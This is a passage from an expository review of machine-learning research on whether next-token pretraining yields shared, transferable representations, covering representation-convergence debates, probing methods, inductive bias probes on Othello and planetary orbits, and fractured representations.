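In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) examined whether such differences matter for later use. They trained models on artificial text generated by processes whose true probabilities they could calculate. The models, like BERT, filled in a masked token from the words on both sides, so the results apply to next-token prediction only by analogy.

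In one experiment, Liu and colleagues generated text from a random grammar and tested whether linear probes could identify hidden grammatical symbols in each sentence. They compared a normally trained transformer with one trained to keep its loss low while making its vectors bad for other tasks. They also tested a lookup table whose vectors were the correct probabilities, which give the lowest possible loss (3.196).

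| Model | Pretraining loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the best loss and the worst probe results, which shows that ordinary training produces more useful vectors than a good loss requires. This is consistent with the theorem about identical predictions. The two transformers' losses are close but not equal, and the probe on the table took as input probabilities, which aren't a linear function of the scores that a softmax head uses.

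Two other comparisons gave the same result. Probe accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off. It was also higher in larger models than in smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the data.

Flatness distinguished the better models. In a flatter model, small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, which is lower for flatter models. The trace was 8.0 after normal training and 19.3 after adversarial training, and probe accuracies on a third task were 55.7% and 50.2%, respectively. Among normally trained transformers with more than 9 million weights, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

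Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why training finds flat solutions. Even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty, so each batch of training data keeps changing its weights after the loss has reached its minimum. They prove that, under plain stochastic gradient descent, this noise makes the weights drift slowly along the set of best solutions towards flatter ones. In a toy language of matched brackets, they prove that the flattest solution counts left and right brackets, while steeper ones can fit the same data with random features. The counting solution still works on unbalanced strings.

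Outside the toy language, the only evidence that flatness causes better transfer is a correlation. The experiments used a different optimiser (AdamW) from the one in the proof, and they cannot be repeated on real text because no model of it gets close enough to the lowest possible loss.

### Concepts as the common content

If models with the same predictions share their last vectors up to a linear map, we can ask what those vectors contain. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper from a different group, propose an answer in terms of hidden concepts. They assume that a text comes from a set of discrete concepts $c$, such as its topic, language and tone, which generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

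$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

The concepts can depend on one another in any way. Under certain conditions, the last vector is then approximately

$$h(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c_i\mid x)]_i+b$$

where the list in brackets has one entry for every possible combination of concepts. In other words, the vector is a linear function of the log-probabilities of those combinations, given the context. These probabilities play a similar role to a belief state, except that the concepts don't change from token to token.

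If true, this would explain several things that researchers do with such vectors. If two contexts differ only in being in English or French, the difference between their vectors comes only from the probabilities of those two languages. The same direction should therefore separate any such pair of contexts, and adding it to a vector should raise the probability the model assigns to the text being in French. A linear probe should also be able to recover the language from the vector.

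The result depends on four assumptions besides a perfect fit to the data:

- The token vectors meet the diversity condition.
- The context and next token together almost determine the concepts.
- The probabilities of the concepts, given a single token, are nearly the same for all the tokens used in the diversity condition.
- For a given context, changing the next token from one of these to another barely changes the log-probabilities of the concepts.

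The third assumption is hard to satisfy because many words reveal a lot about a topic, and in a model with 768 numbers per vector, it has to hold across 769 tokens. The matrix $A$ is also built from the differences that the assumption requires to be small. As these differences shrink, the term that carries the concepts can shrink along with the error, so it isn't clear that the approximation captures most of the vector.

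The starting model also makes the restrictive assumption that once we know the concepts, the earlier words don't help predict the next token. But "York" often follows "New" because of that particular word, so the concepts would have to include details as specific as the last word of the context.

The ICLR 2026 abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* describes the linear map as invertible, but it can't be when the concepts have more combinations than the vector has numbers. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so a vector with a few thousand numbers could hold only a compressed summary of their probabilities.

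The researchers tested the theory on simulated data with known binary concepts. As predicted, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables. This held for several patterns of dependence between the concepts.

To test real models, the researchers used 27 pairs of inputs, where the two inputs in each pair differed in one binary concept. They computed the direction between the two vectors of each pair and trained a linear classifier for each concept. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, each classifier's weights lined up with the direction for its own concept and hardly at all with the others. This fits the theory, but the test is weak because the directions and the classifiers came from the same pairs, so we would expect them to line up. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close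 to right angles. The test also doesn't check whether the vectors contain log-probabilities.

### Convergence between different models

The theorems apply to models that predict the same thing. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images.

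Their main evidence came from comparing language models with vision models on pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the $k$ other pictures with the nearest vectors in the vision model. They then found the $k$ captions nearest to its own caption in the language model and checked how many of the neighbours matched. With $m$ pairs of pictures and captions, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

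$$s=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)\right|$$

where $N_k^{A}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of item $i$ in model $A$. The score rose with the capability of the language model.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes all the distances into account. For each model, we subtract the average vector and make a table $\bar K$ of the dot products between every two items. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

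$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle\bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}$$

Two models that make identical predictions can still score low on either measure, because their representations may differ by a linear map, which can rearrange neighbours and change dot products. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two models contain different information. The theorems about softmax heads also can't explain any convergence between vision models and language models, because vision models don't predict tokens.

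### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, for two reasons. One is their width. For two sets of unrelated random vectors, the expected CKA grows with the ratio of dimensions to items, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparisons they repeated. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because its average by chance is $k/(m-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $m$ items, whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is just under 1%.

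The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They took the level that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed as the threshold $\tau$ and rescaled the observed score $s$:

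$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of models from three families of language models and five families of vision models. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (another global measure) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
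| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and it is weaker than the Platonic one because models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, and the researchers say they found little evidence for global convergence, not that they disproved it.

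In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose why models would agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They suppose that each object has a few attributes, and that each model represents the object by adding up one vector per attribute, using its own weights, plus some noise. Objects that share many attributes are then close together in every good model, but the exact distances depend on the weights. When the researchers separated models' vectors into sparse features, the features typically agreed better across models than the original vectors did.

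They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones, and that the noise seems to fall roughly with the square root of a word's frequency. We would expect this if models estimate each word's position from a limited sample. It suggests that models also represent rare material, which has little influence on the pretraining loss, less consistently.

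### The dispute over global structure

Two replies to Gröger and colleagues followed in September and October 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and don't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. The paper therefore adds a measure meant to be global without depending on exact distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length.

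After the same correction for chance, this overlap also tended to rise with capability. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a lower weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. As they made this test stricter, the scores dropped and the trend flattened for both trees and neighbours. They conclude that models converge at both scales on which items belong together, but much less on the distances between them. However, at the strictest setting, a difference of only 1% in length reduces a link's weight to practically zero, compared with about 37% at the middle setting.

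*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questions whether spanning trees measure global structure. Every tree must link each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the paper's comparisons of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Most of the evidence from trees is therefore evidence about nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the paper did not establish a trend with model size.

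They also object to the correction itself, because the observed maximum and the shuffled maximum can come from different layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, and another has 0.35 and 0.30. Correcting the best pair by its own chance level gives 0.33. Correcting the maximum gives no more than 0.14, because the second pair's chance level raises the threshold to at least 0.30. If larger models have more layer pairs with a high chance level, their corrected scores can fall even while their best-matching layers become more alike.

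In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from features of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

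Searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score, and Gröger and colleagues showed that it stays inflated if each pair is corrected separately before taking the maximum. Their method is a sound test of whether any layers match better than chance. It is less suited to measuring how the strength of the match changes with model size, because the threshold changes with size too. Choosing the layers in advance avoids the search but may miss the layers that match best.

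The evidence from neighbours is also disputed. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues reported that the nearest-neighbour score falls sharply on larger test sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that this is at least partly an effect of scale. Among 1,000 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%. When they kept the proportion fixed, the score stayed nearly stable in several tests. This explains the drop, but the limit that Koepke and colleagues found remains, because models that agree about the closest 1% but not the closest 0.01% share only the coarser structure.

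Even a perfect match between two models' vectors wouldn't settle what those vectors represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. A state that occurs whenever a dog is present also occurs with the pattern of light that the dog reflects, and sometimes with a horse in bad light. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents. Two models could arrange pictures and captions in the same way because both respond to the same accidental correlate, such as the grass in photographs of cows. On one influential view, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what the vectors do inside each model. This requires interventions like the one that swapped a transformer's beliefs about one simulated agent and changed its predictions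 accordingly.

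## Does the representation carry over to tasks the model was not trained on?

If pretraining gives a model an all-purpose representation, a simple readout or a little finetuning should be enough to apply that representation to a task the model was not trained on. Theory gives conditions under which this works. But some models that predict planetary orbits or legal board-game moves almost perfectly generalise poorly when finetuned on closely related tasks.

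### Tasks that are predictions in disguise

The easiest case is a task we can phrase as completing a sentence, as in GPT-1's sentiment test. To classify a film review as positive or negative, we could add "Overall, the film was" and compare the probabilities the model gives to words such as "great" and "terrible". Wang credits Saunshi and colleagues (2021) with showing that next-word prediction helps with classification tasks of this form, and with quantifying the remaining error.

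A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, shows why good prediction helps. For a given context, the total variation distance between the source's probabilities and the model's is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Suppose the KL divergence after "Overall, the film was" is 0.02 nats. The model's total probability for any set of words is wrong by at most 10 percentage points. If the source continues a review with a positive word 50% of the time and a negative word 20% of the time, the model gives at least 40% to the positive words and at most 30% to the negative ones, so it still picks the right label.

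However, the pretraining loss limits only the average error over all contexts. If contexts like this one make up 1% of the training text, the KL divergence on them could be as high as 2 nats even when the average is 0.02 nats. The inequality then gives a limit of 1, which holds for any model.

Like success with prompting, this kind of transfer also requires nothing in particular from the model's internals.

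### Words that share contexts

Wang's own results concern the vectors. The first is about the token vectors $w_v$ that the softmax head compares with the context. Linguists have long observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. "Monday" and "Tuesday" share most of theirs, while "Monday" and "photosynthesis" share few. Wang measures this with the Hellinger distance $H$ between the contexts of two tokens:

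$$H^2(v_1,v_2)=1-\sum_c\sqrt{p(c\mid v_1)\,p(c\mid v_2)}$$

Here $p(c\mid v)$ is the probability that an occurrence of token $v$ has the context $c$. The distance is 0 if each context is equally likely for both tokens, and 1 if the tokens never share a context.

The proof turns prediction around. A model that predicts tokens from contexts also implies, by Bayes' rule, which contexts each token occurs in. If $\epsilon$ is the average KL divergence of the model's predictions, then

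$$\sum_v p(v)\,D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid v)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid v)\big)\le\epsilon$$

where $p(v)$ is the frequency of token $v$. Accurate prediction therefore forces the model to be right about the contexts of frequent tokens. With a softmax head, the implied probability of context $c$ given token $v$ is proportional to $e^{w_v^Th(c)}$ times a factor that is the same for all tokens. The only thing that can make two tokens' contexts differ is a difference between their vectors. If $d$ is the distance between the two vectors, Wang proves that

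$$\sqrt{1-e^{-b^2d^2/8}}-\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}}\;\le\;H\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-B^2d^2/8}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}}$$

Without the two error terms, this would mean that tokens with nearby vectors occur in similar contexts and tokens with distant vectors do not. The constants $b$ and $B$ depend on how widely the context vectors spread in each direction. Stretching the vectors as in the "tea" and "coffee" example leaves every prediction unchanged but can move $b$ and $B$ so far apart that the bounds give little information.

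The theorem is much weaker for real models than it sounds because its error term depends on $p_{\min}$, the frequency of the rarer of the two tokens. Even the more favourable of the two scaling fits for Chinchilla implies a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats. If the rarer token is "the", which makes up roughly 5% of English text, the error term is about 1.5, but $H$ can't exceed 1. For a token that appears once in every 10,000, the KL divergence would have to be a millionth of a nat to reduce the error term to 0.1.

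The pattern can still hold where the bound is useless. In a simulation, Wang trained a small model only to predict the next token of artificial text whose tokens belonged to 16 unlabeled groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between two groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference between their contexts. So the model learned most of the ordering, though the simulation was built to match the theory.

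### Reading a new property from the context vector

Most uses of a representation need a vector for a whole context, not for a single word. For these, Wang bounds how much worse a linear probe does than the best possible classifier. One part of the bound comes from fitting the probe to a limited number of labelled examples, and it shrinks as that number grows. The other part comes from pretraining, and more labelled data does not remove it.

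The pretraining part is small only under a compatibility condition, which is roughly that the evidence for each class is close to a linear function of the context vector. Next-token prediction makes this plausible for properties that influence which words come next. A review's sentiment shifts the probabilities of many later words, and the head computes those probabilities from a linear function of the vector. Whether the review contains an even number of letters affects almost none of those probabilities, so the prediction loss gives us no reason to expect the vector to encode it linearly.

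This argument depends heavily on the condition that the new task fits the geometry that prediction produces, which is close to what a defender of all-purpose representations would want to prove. We can use the theorem to explain why probes succeed on many properties of text, but not to predict which ones. The experiments in which transformers with nearly equal losses gave different probe accuracies also show that the loss doesn't determine this part of the error.

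### Which layer to read

The best vector for a new task may come from a layer before the last. *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Skean and colleagues for the view that a language model's early layers encode context well. These layers determine what an ambiguous word such as "bank" means in its sentence, while keeping fine detail about it. *NITP* also cites work that found the most semantic detail in the early layers and less in the deeper ones, which keep mainly what the model needs to choose the next token. Similarly, in the transformer that tracked 36 belief states, the last layer had lost many distinctions that the earlier ones still held.

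Zhang and colleagues argue that next-token training supervises the last vector too weakly. Each training example pulls the vector mainly towards the token that came next and away from a few likely alternatives. Movement in other directions hardly changes the loss. They found that, over the course of pretraining, the last vectors spread over fewer and fewer effective dimensions and pointed in increasingly similar directions.

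Their remedy is to train the model to also predict, at each position, the vector that its own early layers will compute for the next token. The extra loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the prediction and that vector. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights this way. For the largest, they report gains of 5.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects), 6.4 on C3 (Chinese reading comprehension) and 4.3 on CommonsenseQA, with about 2% more training computation.

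If their explanation is right, ordinary next-token training leaves useful structure out of the representation. But benchmark scores measure the whole model's answers, so they can't show that better geometry caused the gains. The number of effective dimensions may also be a poor measure of a representation's quality. In the Manhattan experiment, the next-latent model used a third as many dimensions as the ordinary one but handled detours better.

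### Testing how a model generalises

Unlike linear probes, the inductive bias probe tests whether a model relies on the information in its vectors when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test.

Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner's inductive bias determines how it extends them to new cases. If a model has learned that its data come from an underlying state, such as the position of the pieces in a game, it should favour rules that depend on that state.

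Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The tokens mean "step right", "step left" and "stay", and the walker starts at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers pretrain a model to predict the next token of such sequences, and then test it as follows:

1. They give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They finetune the model on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
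3. They record the labels that the finetuned model gives to other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting each time from the same pretrained model.

The probe then asks how often the finetuned models treat two sequences alike. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that the model gives to sequence $x$ after finetuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the true state. The two measures are

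$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects states, meaning it gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state. D-IB measures whether the model distinguishes states, meaning it doesn't always give the same label to sequences that end in different states. A model that gives every sequence the same label respects states perfectly but doesn't distinguish them at all, so a good model has to score well on both measures. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

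In the five-position problem, all the pretrained models always chose a legal next step. But a pretrained transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting positions and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a single running state forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The scores were higher with fewer positions.

### Othello boards and legal moves

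Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, with the board as the state. In the table, the RNN, the LSTM and the two Mamba models all carry a running state from token to token. "Untrained" models start finetuning from random weights. The last two columns give accuracy on a separate task, in which the model predicts after each move whether the board holds more black or more white discs.

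| Architecture | Respecting boards: untrained | Pretrained | Distinguishing boards: untrained | Pretrained | Disc majority: untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

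More than 99% of the pretrained models' top choices were legal moves, but the models' probe scores were mediocre. Pretraining lowered the transformer's distinguishing score and didn't improve its respecting score. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the board as the basis for learning new tasks.

They also looked for what the models use instead. The finetuned models were more likely to give two different boards the same label when the boards allowed the same next moves than when their legal moves differed. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others, and the other four architectures showed the same pattern. The researchers also finetuned a Mamba model to write out the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. We would expect this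 bias if the squares that affect the next move receive the strongest training signal, as Rofin and colleagues' measurements suggest.

The results in the last two columns of the table are more favourable. Pretraining improved accuracy on disc majority in every architecture, and the transformer's error rate fell from 24.6% to 4.4%. The same happened on two other tasks that depend on the board, one about the balance between its top and bottom halves and one about the discs on its edge. Legal moves alone don't determine the answers, so pretraining must have given the models something useful about the rest of the board.

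To connect the two sets of results, the paper combines the probe's measures into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance on the three tasks. It concludes that models with better probe scores transfer better. But it gives the correlations without their signs. If we recompute them from the published figures for all ten models, the correlations with accuracy are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so models with a higher ratio tended to do worse. The untrained RNN has an extreme ratio that strongly affects these figures, but either way they don't support the paper's conclusion.

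The probe's scores also depend on how much finetuning data the model gets. With 10 examples, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting boards and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Giving each board a random label is also a harsh test, because boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels, which is rare in real tasks. The probe is good evidence that the models don't by default use the board to generalise from a few examples, but the other three tasks show that pretraining can still help a great deal.

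### Good orbits, wrong forces

The experiment that gave the paper its fame concerns planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applies to problems far from astronomy:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that can predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, has also learned Newton's law of gravitation, which explains them.

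The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. Positions were recorded at regular intervals, and each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

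The researchers first used a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous quantities. They finetuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The finetuned models often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

Then they finetuned the model to output the force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the time steps, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they finetuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems, tested it on others, and used symbolic regression to describe the result. This method searches through formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. It never found Newton's law. On different samples of the model's predictions it returned formulas such as

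$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor that averages the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

One objection is that the comparison is unfair because the simple predictor was given the masses. The force depends on a planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun, so no model could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including the true force at two time steps of each test system in the finetuning data. This fixes the effect of the masses and leaves only the distance to vary. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly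 moves the other. Symbolic regression then gave $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$, which is simpler but still wrong.

The results clearly show that the model's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the model applies different laws to different data. The five formulas come from five random samples of one finetuned model's predictions, and that fixed model computes a single function. When predictions are poor, a search through formulas can easily find a different bad fit for each sample.

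### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three choices in Vafa and colleagues' training setup.

The first is the division of space into bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant ones, and the model has to learn the map of space from data. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the token vectors of the published orbit model and recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. The recovered positions of points on a circle formed four blurry clouds. A model with such a poor map can hardly compute the distance $r$ in Newton's law.

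They then measured how well a map forms in a simpler case, where a point swings back and forth along a line. If $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens, the error of the linear map followed

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. In larger runs, additional data helped less, and cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped far more than making the vectors longer.

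Another solution is to have the model read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their second problem, the accumulation of errors. The model takes its own slightly wrong predictions as input, so the predicted orbit drifts further off with each step, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. When the researchers added a moderate amount of random noise to the positions during training, the model learned to correct for such errors. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave better orbits than the best choice of bins at every dataset size they tested.

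These two changes gave the model accurate orbits and an accurate map, but not a precise representation of the force, which required a third change, to the context length. The table gives the best linear probe results from any layer.

| Positions in the context | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

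A little mechanics explains the top row. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\vec a_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then for short steps

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The model only has to add the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that is given only two positions almost has to compute the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it.

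The models in both rows had the same training objective and data, so predicting the next position doesn't by itself lead a transformer to represent forces. If anything, it favours ellipses, since the models with longer contexts made smaller errors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a curve fitted to many points less than a force computed from two. They had to remove information that improves prediction to get a model that used Newton's account instead of Kepler's.

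In the original result, then, the model with a long context did learn its training objective, for which forces weren't the best approach. An ellipse, together with the planet's position and direction, also contains everything needed to predict the rest of the orbit, so it is a good belief state. It is less useful for a task about forces, because the force still has to be computed from it.

Other evidence points to the architecture. In the five-position problem, the transformer did worse than all four other architectures trained on the same data and objective. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its structure did recover the law of gravitation from orbits. Wang shows mathematically that a network that applies one block repeatedly can approximate some representations much better than others with the same loss.

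But Liu and colleagues don't reverse the original finding. They used linear probes and didn't finetune their models to output forces, so we don't know how the two-position model would generalise from a few examples. Their planets also all orbit a sun of the same mass, so acceleration depends only on position. A model could represent acceleration accurately without representing how gravity depends on mass.

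### From orbit models to language models

It isn't clear how far findings from a transformer trained only on coordinates apply to one trained on the internet. Training on the orbit data rewards a single skill, and knowing the forces helps with it only indirectly. But text about planets includes textbooks, worked problems and engineers' calculations, where the next token is often a force or depends on one. Circuit sharing is another reason for optimism, because the more varied the data, the fewer features there are that don't help with any of it.

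However, the orbit model had advantages that a language model lacks. Its training data was 20 billion tokens on one simple, noise-free subject, while a language model's training data covers most subjects in far less text, with errors and gaps. Liu and colleagues suspect that any method of splitting continuous quantities into tokens could produce poor maps of them, and language models also process numbers as tokens.

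Vafa and colleagues ran one small test on three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the orbit but didn't say that the values were forces. Across five solar systems, most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law for any of the models.

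All three models had certainly been trained on many statements of Newton's law, so their failure doesn't mean they lacked it. Either they didn't recognise that it applied, or they couldn't carry out hundreds of calculations reliably in one answer. They had also gone through extensive post-training, so the test is weak evidence about what pretraining gives a model. It is even weaker evidence about current models, because these three date from the first half of 2025.

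Vafa and colleagues also cite studies with contrary results, in which language models inferred a fact that their training documents implied only when taken together, then used it in new tasks. The small experiments appear to show that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise according to the process behind its data, but we can't infer from them how often a large language model fails to do so.

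### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues offer a broader explanation for why a model might perform well but transfer poorly. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce representations with two faults. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. Ideally, the network would have a single mechanism for each concept, separate from the others.

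The evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Researchers can also plot the output of any neuron inside the network at every pixel, which gives a picture that shows what that neuron contributes.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then produced variations on the networks that generated the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons or connections. No one set a target, and over many generations one line of images led to a picture of a skull.

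Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that computes the same function. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

The networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network has no symmetric neurons until the output layer, so it seems to draw the two halves of the skull separately. Changing one weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

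They checked several other explanations for the disorder. It remained when they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones, when they changed the weights in random directions, and when they used a more common type of neuron. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters most. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th generations, long before anything like a face, and later pictures inherited it. The trained network was optimized directly to reproduce the finished skull, so nothing in its training favored learning symmetry first. Earlier work also suggests that the problem comes more from the fixed target than from gradient descent. When researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a given image, without people choosing along the way, the resulting networks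 were much larger than the originals.

The experiment shows that networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in their potential for change. It is weaker evidence about what training usually does to a language model. A network that only has to draw one skull is trained on every possible input, so it never has to generalise and its task doesn't reward a compact solution. A language model's task does, because the model can't store every context it processes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that much more data might unify a fractured representation. For example, a network trained on thousands of skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric.

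For language models, the hypothesis is a conjecture, and there is little behavioural evidence for it. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

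Such failures may have simpler causes. The tendency to keep a sentence grammatical can interfere with replacing its words, which isn't a problem with a list of numbers. Kumar and colleagues also argue that a model that stops making a mistake may still be fractured inside, as the trained skull network is. That is true, but it means that success on a task doesn't count against the hypothesis even though failure counts in its favour, so only evidence from inside the models can settle the matter.

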